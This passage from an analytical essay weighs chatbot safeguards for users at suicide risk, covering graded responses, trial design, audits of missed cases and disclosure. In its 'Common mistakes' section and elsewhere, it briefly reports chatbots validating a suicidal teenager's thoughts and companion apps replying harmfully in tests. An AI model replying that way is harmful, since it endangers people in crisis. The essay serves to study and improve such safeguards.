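If the example service asks every flagged user a supportive question, the net benefit is about 145,000, nearly as good as finding the 148,500 true cases without a mistake. If it could and did alert a contact for every one of these users, the net benefit would be about −1,183,000, much worse than doing nothing. The flags are identical in both cases, so the positive predictive value is too. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues for this reason that net benefit, rather than positive predictive value, should determine the threshold. It adds that the calculation may show an intervention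 is not worth using for any patient.

Net benefit can also show when targeting is unnecessary. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* compared two ways of screening people in treatment for opioid dependence. When the risk required to justify screening someone was 0.06% or lower, screening everyone was about as good as screening only those a model selected. Above that threshold, using the model was better. At 0.06%, missing a case is considered about 1,700 times as bad as screening someone unnecessarily, so a safeguard has to be almost harmless to users who don't need it before a company can apply it to everyone.

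### A graded scheme for the example service

A single yes-or-no flag cannot support responses that require such different levels of certainty. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) points out that a company with only such a flag must either treat every disclosure as an emergency or respond too weakly to someone in imminent danger. It calls an ordered scale the minimum needed for a proportionate response. Clinicians already have such a scale, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which Saltz and Leibowicz describe as a common language for the severity of risk.

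NICE objects to risk categories, so the levels below describe what a user has said so far and don't predict what she will do. A low level is never a reason to withhold help from her.

The scheme uses the detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. After a supportive question, 90% of the flagged true cases and 30% of the other flagged users are assumed to mention suicidal thoughts or give an unclear answer. About 70% of the true cases and 5% of the others appear to describe a plan or intent. These response rates are invented, and a real company would have to measure them.

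| Step | Trigger | Users a week | True cases among them | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good defaults | None | 100 million | 0.15% | None |
| Gentle check | Any flag | 1,147,000 | 13% | 0.3% |
| Crisis resources | Any suicidal thoughts, or an unclear answer | 433,000 | 31% | 0.8% |
| Human review | An apparent plan or intent | 154,000 | 68% | 20% |
| Alert to a chosen contact | A reviewer finds serious danger | 4,800 | 92% | 57% |

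The last row assumes, as before, that reviewers are right 85% of the time and that 5% of users have a contact. A user who writes that she is about to end her life goes straight to crisis resources and human review, without the chatbot first asking a gentle question.

By default, the model responds to every user's distress with care, does not endorse hopeless beliefs and refuses to give information on methods of suicide or self-harm. These safeguards need no individual consent and no process for returning a user to a lower level of protection, because they apply to everyone.

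In a gentle check, the chatbot first does what the user asked, then mentions what it noticed. For example, if a user wants to shorten an email about sick leave that mentions "being a burden", the chatbot might shorten it and then ask whether she means missing work or has been thinking about suicide. She doesn't have to answer. If she says she is only tired, the chatbot accepts that and doesn't ask again about the same remark. It can ask again if it notices a new sign, since some people in crisis deny it.

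**Crisis resources within a continuing conversation.** The chatbot offers a user a helpline, asks what might stop her from using it, and keeps talking with her. It can also help her write to a friend. She can decline any offer or dismiss the resources. Once the immediate concern has passed, the resources shrink to a small link that she can use to reopen them. California law already requires the helpline referral when a user expresses suicidal ideation.

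Giving a model such a protocol can greatly improve its responses. Areias and colleagues gave two models instructions for handling risk whenever their detection system confirmed it. Psychologists rated whether the replies in simulated conversations were proportionate, with suitable questions, resources and follow-up. The estimated chance of a proper response rose from 63% to 88% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. The instructions did not make GPT-5-chat overreact more often, and they raised Qwen's rate of overreaction only from 6.5% to 8.1%.

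In human review, a trained person reads the conversation and decides whether the danger is serious. The chatbot company explains this at sign-up, lets users opt out, and tells them before a review begins. The reviewer can offer the user a conversation with a trained person. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newsletter Platformer that OpenAI was exploring ways to connect people with mental health experts more directly. If the reviewer finds no serious danger, the chatbot company tells the user, closes the case, and does not count the mistaken flag against them later.

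Asking users a question before sending any of them to review reduces the number of full-time reviewers needed from about 4,800 to 640, assuming ten minutes per user. The serious drawback is that about 44,600 true cases flagged by the system never reach a reviewer. Two-thirds of them still receive crisis resources, and the rest get only the question.

With only 300 reviewers, the service could read about 72,000 conversations a week, fewer than half of those that meet the trigger. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* reports that health systems choose their thresholds based on capacity, accuracy and how well the help works. That is reasonable, but a company that raises its threshold because it lacks staff should say so, rather than describe the users it excluded as safe.

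An alert goes only to a contact the user has named, and only after she has had a chance to reach out herself. It includes any instructions she left for that contact. A second message lets her tell the contact that she is safe or that the alert was a mistake. The same conversation doesn't trigger another alert unless the danger increases.

The scheme does not call emergency services automatically. Even after review, certainty is 92%, just below the 93% required for a typical true case. A reviewer could make the call if a user describes an attempt that is under way or about to begin, because the benefit is then much greater. The reviewer should first consider whether a visit from emergency services could endanger the user.

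### Changing the scheme for a companion app

People come to a companion app to talk about their lives, so more of them may be at risk. Suppose an app has 1 million weekly users and 1% of them are true cases, which is about the share of sessions that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury in the random sample from Ash. The same detector would flag 9,900 true cases and 9,900 other users, so half of its flags would be correct. The app could reasonably offer crisis resources with the first question instead of waiting for an answer.

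Sending an alert directly from a flag would still be wrong, because 50% is below the required 57%. Reading every flagged conversation would also take about 80 full-time reviewers, which is a lot for a service of that size.

The company should first fund improvements to the default replies, because companion apps often responded harmfully in Liao and colleagues' tests. If harmful replies caused 10% of suicide attempts among its users, halving that harm would prevent 5% of all attempts. The safety plan and calls would prevent fewer, even with 50% sensitivity and 50% uptake.

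The replies are harder to correct in a companion app because the app sells warmth. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how skilled clinicians acknowledge a patient's pain while gently questioning distorted beliefs, such as "everyone would be better off without me." A companion character can do the same. If it drops its usual voice and recites a phone number, the user may feel that the one person who understood her has left. The character should stay in the conversation, be honest that it is an AI, and return to ordinary talk afterward. It should also encourage other relationships well before a crisis, since a user who relies on the character alone will have nobody to name as a contact.

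### Changing the scheme for minors

In a service for teenagers, a parent usually replaces the chosen contact. A parent is the best person to call for many teenagers, but if a 15-year-old's father might react with violence, the harm of a false alarm could be 500 hours instead of 100, and the certainty required for an alert would rise from 57% to 87%. Even a correct alert might do her more harm than good. The service should therefore let teenagers suggest another trusted adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, and its reviewers should look for signs that home is unsafe.

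The gentle check needs similar care. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) sets out criteria for testing chatbots with simulated teenagers, including whether the chatbot acknowledges a concern about harm without blame, checks for immediate danger and suggests a feasible route to protection. Telling their parents, for example, is not feasible for every teenager. The tests also vary how the simulated teenager responds to an offer of help, which is useful because a scheme that works only when the user accepts will fail many of the people it is for.

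Parents also need to know what the alerts can miss. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, describes tests in which researchers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. None produced an alert. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics did, so the institute suspects alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is.

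With so few accounts, the true alert rate for new ones could still be as high as about one in five. But if the institute is right, the design is dangerous for a teenager who opens an account during a crisis. A system should use a user's history to interpret ambiguous remarks, but an explicit statement of intent should be enough to trigger an alert without any history.

The institute, which receives some funding from companies whose products it evaluates, also found that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of warranted crisis referrals across the mental health conditions it tested. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A scheme for minors therefore cannot rely on age prediction alone, and the adult version has to be safe for the teenagers who end up using it.

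*What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* lists figures that OpenAI has not published, including how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one. The first and last of these are needed to calculate uptake and sensitivity, two of the three numbers in the break-even formula, so without them nobody outside the company can estimate how much the alerts achieve.

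### Common mistakes

Counts of flags or referrals don't show that anybody got help. In one of Liao and colleagues' simulated conversations, Grok 4.3 gave a suicidal teenage girl two crisis lines in the same reply that validated her suicidal thoughts. In a count of referrals, that reply would be a success. The rating scale that Areias and colleagues used is more informative because it separates proportionate replies from those that do too little, do too much or ignore the risk.

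A targeted measure prevents nothing if nobody accepts the help it offers or the help doesn't work, however sensitive the detector is. Seyedsalehi and Fazel agree that prediction models are useful only when linked to effective help that can reach enough people. More detection can even make things worse if it produces more flags than staff can handle. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Before lowering a threshold, a company should work out who will respond to the additional flags and what they will be able to do.

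**Even light measures can cause harm.** In SPOT, offering an online skills course raised the risk of self-harm by about 29%. If a chatbot company offered such a course to all flagged users, and they accounted for 13% of future self-harm, the total would rise by almost 4%, more than cancelling the benefit of a population-wide measure that prevented 3%. The trial's margin of error was wide, so the increase in the total could be from 0.3% to 8%, and chatbot users might respond differently. But a company that assumed *H* was zero because the course was gentle would offer it to everyone it flagged and have no reason to check for harm.

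## Testing the choice after release

To find out whether a skills course, an alert or a new default reply does harm, a company has to compare people who receive it with similar people who don't. Because suicide is rare, both groups must be very large.

### How many users a trial needs

Trials usually aim for 80% power. This means that if the measure works as well as assumed, the trial has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If *p*₁ is the yearly risk without the measure and *p*₂ is the risk with it:

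**Users in each group = 7.85 × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

The 7.85 is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and 0.84 from the 80% power.

Suppose a measure lowers suicide deaths by 10%, from 15 to 13.5 per 100,000 people a year. The formula gives 9.9 million users in each group. With 10 million in each, about 1,500 people would die by suicide without the measure and 1,350 with it. Chance typically shifts the difference by about 53 deaths, so a true difference of 150 is usually large enough to detect.

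| Outcome within a year | Risk without the measure | Reduction | Users in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide death | 15 per 100,000 | 10% | 9.9 million |
| Suicide death | 15 per 100,000 | 3% | 115 million |
| Suicide attempt | 600 per 100,000 | 10% | 247,000 |
| Suicide attempt | 600 per 100,000 | 3% | 2.8 million |
| Suicide attempt, flagged users only | 800 per 100,000 | 8.5% | 258,000 |

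The last row assumes that half of flagged users accept help that reduces attempts by 17%. In a week, the example service flags more than twice as many people as that trial would need. A trial of a population-wide measure that prevents 3% of deaths would need more than twice as many users as the service has, though ChatGPT has enough users.

However, neither company would see the deaths, because someone who stops using an account may have died, found a new job or switched to another chatbot.

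### Finding out what happened to users

The most direct solution is to match accounts with death records. A research center could hold the list of users in each group, ask a registry to match it, and give the company only the total number of deaths in each group, so the company would never learn which users had died.

But an account may contain only an email address and an unverified date of birth. If matching accounts to death records found 60% of the deaths in each group, the trial would need 16.6 million users per group instead of 9.9 million. If the trial also required consent and only 10% of the example service's users agreed, it would have 10 million people in total. Registries also differ between countries, and officials record some suicides as accidents. By the time a year of deaths is on record, the company may have replaced the model it was testing.

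Health records would also show harms short of death. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) proposes that clinicians report episodes that a chatbot may have contributed to and invite patients to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers would link the transcripts to records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. They would keep names separate from conversations and work in secure systems. This method would miss people who never see a clinician, including some who use a chatbot because they don't see one.

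Surveys are easier, but they can make a safeguard look better than it is. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a mental health chatbot. Depression and anxiety had fallen considerably by the tenth week, yet 57% of participants were in a group whose symptoms did not respond. The study also had no comparison group, and people who seek help when they feel especially bad often improve without it. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, 2026) surveyed 1,284 new users of Ash inside the app at the start and again in the fourth week. An in-app survey can't reach people who have stopped using the app.

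Even with a comparison group, survey results can be biased if the safeguard affects who answers. Suppose 1% of users attempt suicide both with and without alerts, but alerts make those who attempted it 20% less likely to answer the company's survey. The survey would show about 20% fewer attempts among users with alerts, even though the true rates are the same.

Short-term outcomes, such as whether someone contacts a helpline, are much more common and appear within hours. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI in a crisis and interviewed 16 mental health experts. They suggest that a good response makes the user more ready to take a positive step, such as contacting another person, and defuses any plan to do harm. A chatbot could ask about this readiness before and after it offers help. Morrin would also ask how agitated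 the person feels, how strong the urge to keep chatting is, and how they slept that night.

Short-term outcomes such as uptake can favor the wrong measure. In SPOT, the trial of online outreach, uptake alone would have favored the skills course, which seemed to increase self-harm. A company can use short-term outcomes to reject measures that nobody uses, but it still needs to follow some users for longer.

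Even immediate outcomes need to be compared with what happens without the safeguard. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, OpenAI said that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended a chat within five minutes of a break reminder. The company presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but many of those teenagers might have been about to stop anyway. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random tenth of the teenagers who were due to see one. If 40% of that group also stopped within five minutes of when the reminder was due, the reminder would have changed the behavior of fewer than one in ten.

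### Choosing a design

Randomly assigning individual users works best for population-wide measures, such as default replies and break reminders. The two groups should differ only by chance, and a large service can form them in a day. This design is less useful for a measure that people hear about. If alerts make users afraid to write openly, some users in the comparison group will have read about the alerts and stopped writing openly too, so comparing the groups would not reveal the harm.

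Staggered release by region can detect such effects. The company introduces the measure in a few regions at a time, in random order, and compares regions that have it with those that don't yet have it. This suits population-wide measures that come with publicity, and also the launch of a whole alert system. Researchers can use regional death statistics, so they don't have to match users' accounts to death records.

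Regional statistics include people who don't use the product, which makes the signal much weaker. If half the population uses it, a 10% reduction among users is a 5% reduction in the region, and the trial needs about 41 million people in each group, or about a billion in each if only a tenth of the population uses it. Regions also differ for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and with only 20 regions, a factory closure in one could hide the effect.

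For targeted measures, the best design is often to randomize borderline cases. In the graded scheme, human review requires a 20% chance that the user is a true case. The example service could continue to review everyone above 25% and nobody below 15%, and randomly choose whom to review in between. If about 1.2% of the borderline users would attempt suicide within a year, and review leads to help that reduces attempts by 8.5%, the trial needs about 171,000 people in each group. With 20,000 new borderline users a week, enrolling both groups would take four months.

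A company with too few reviewers can't review every borderline user, and a lottery is a fair way to choose among them. If the company won't randomize, it can compare users just above the cutoff with those just below, who should be very similar. Either method measures how well review works only for users near the cutoff, not for someone who has described a detailed plan.

### Experiments on people in crisis

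The most serious objection to a trial is that it may deny help to someone who then dies. No trial should therefore withhold a response that is known to work, and anyone in immediate danger should receive the strongest suitable help, whatever their group. Everyone else in the comparison group should still get good replies and crisis resources. The trial would randomize only the additional step, and only while nobody knows whether it helps, as was the case with SPOT's skills course.

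Consent is harder because someone in despair can't calmly weigh a research form, and showing her one could end the conversation. The company could ask users when they sign up, before any crisis, and let them leave the study at any time, but users who distrust the company would probably decline. For a very light measure, an independent ethics board might allow a trial without individual consent, as happened in SPOT. Going without consent would be much harder to justify for a measure that tells somebody else about a user's thoughts.

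Companies already change their models for all users at once, which exposes more people to any harm than a trial would and leaves no comparison group for detecting it. This is a good reason to run trials, although some people will object to a company experimenting on its customers. It doesn't justify letting the company supervise them. Outside experts should see the results as they come in and be able to stop the trial, and the company should commit before the trial starts to publishing the outcome.

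Researchers often avoid these problems by excluding people at risk. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of chatbots that imitate their users, screened out anyone with suicidal thoughts. Their exclusion protected them during the study, but they can still use similar products that nobody has tested on people like them. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) describes another approach. In this randomized study of AI stress support, researchers gave all participants helpline numbers and checked daily for signs of risk. They had an approved plan for responding but flagged nobody, so the plan remained untested.

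### Estimating the cases a system misses

To estimate sensitivity, a company has to draw a random sample of the users it didn't flag and have clinicians read their conversations.

If the clinicians find no missed cases, the rule of three limits how many there could still be, and the rule follows from simple probability. If a share *p* of unflagged users are missed cases, the chance that one randomly chosen user is not a missed case is 1 − *p*, and the chance of finding none among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

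**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. If reviewers find one missed case, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

The table applies the rule to the 98.9 million users whom the example service doesn't flag. It assumes that the system correctly flags 148,500 people and that reviewers find no missed cases.

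| Unflagged users reviewed | Upper limit on missed cases | Sensitivity is at least | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 494,000 | 23% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 99,000 | 60% | 500 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 83% | 1,700 |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 98% | 16,700 |

A sample of 600 proves very little when cases are this rare. In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues used the same rule to conclude that at most 0.5% of conversations lacked crisis resources they should have had. Only 1% of the conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, so that limit alone would be consistent with half of those cases lacking the resources.

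The company can find missed cases faster by reviewing more users who scored just below the cutoff. It must still sample users with lower scores, because someone who describes a crisis indirectly may score very low. Reviewers also miss cases, and if they recognize only 85% of true cases, each limit in the table rises by about 18%.

AI could reduce the work of reviewing replies. Bentley and colleagues had clinicians and an AI judge rate how safely chatbots responded to simulated users. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. An AI judge could therefore screen a much larger sample of replies. But it may miss the same indirect language as the detector, so people should also read some conversations that neither system flagged.

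### What to publish

Outsiders need six kinds of figures to judge a combination of safeguards. The last column shows what OpenAI's posts about these safeguards contain.

| Figure | What makes it useful | From OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The definition, the period, and whether it counts users or messages | 0.15% of weekly users in October 2025 |
| Sensitivity | An estimate from a random sample, with its margin of error | No figure |
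| False alarms | The share of flags that are wrong and the number of people affected | No figure |
| Time to human response | The typical time and the slowest tenth, including nights | An aim of under one hour |
| Uptake of help | The share of users who set up alerts and the share of flagged users who accept help | "Encouraging engagement" and "good adoption" |
| Results by group | Sensitivity and false alarms by age and language, with other groups from voluntary studies | No figures |

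OpenAI's target time for Trusted Contact reviews is less useful than measured times would be. If a company reviewed 90% of cases in 20 minutes and the rest in eight hours, it could truthfully report a typical time of 20 minutes without disclosing the eight-hour waits.

OpenAI acknowledges that changing definitions can also make it impossible to track progress. A company can fix this by applying the old and new definitions to the same sample. If 0.15% of users show signs of planning or intent under the old definition and 0.20% under the new one, readers will know that the change in definition caused the increase.

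Companies now publish the most detail about how their models perform on tests. In September 2026 OpenAI released an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). Outsiders can use it to compare replies, but it doesn't measure what happens to the people who receive them. Stanford researchers who built a test for flattery and delusions warn that a strong score on it is not evidence that a model is clinically safe. As Morrin points out, tests also lose value once companies train on them, so auditors should keep some of theirs secret.

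### Outside audits

Independent testers can already test a lot without a company's help. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with teen accounts shortly before the teen version launched in August 2026 and repeated the same prompts afterward. This made the launch a natural experiment, although OpenAI could have made other changes to ChatGPT in the same weeks.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected the findings. According to 凤凰网, the company said that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent and teenager link their accounts, so most of the tests might have ended too early. The institute answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. Testers without access to OpenAI's logs can't settle this dispute, but an auditor with access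 could check when each account's alerts became active and whether the system flagged the messages. The delay matters to families too, since a parent who links an account because of an immediate worry may assume that the alerts already work.

Companies have begun to give outsiders more access. The research organization Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. The evaluation did not follow real users, but OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymized information about how people talk to their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes respond poorly to fiction and role-play about suicide.

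In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would examine its systems from inside the company. But the six-week project described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* tests for behavior such as deception, not the handling of suicide risk. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that access appeared much more restricted than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

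A useful audit of suicide safeguards would need less access than that. The auditor should choose the random sample of unflagged conversations, since a company could otherwise pick a favorable one. The auditor should also time real reviews and check the published figures against the logs. In a short policy paper, Stanford researchers recommend that governments designate trusted independent evaluators and require companies to report. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) also recommends mandatory transparency, along with legislative review of the effects of chatbot laws after they pass. Such a review would be more informative if a new duty applied to some services a few months before others, because the later ones would provide a comparison.
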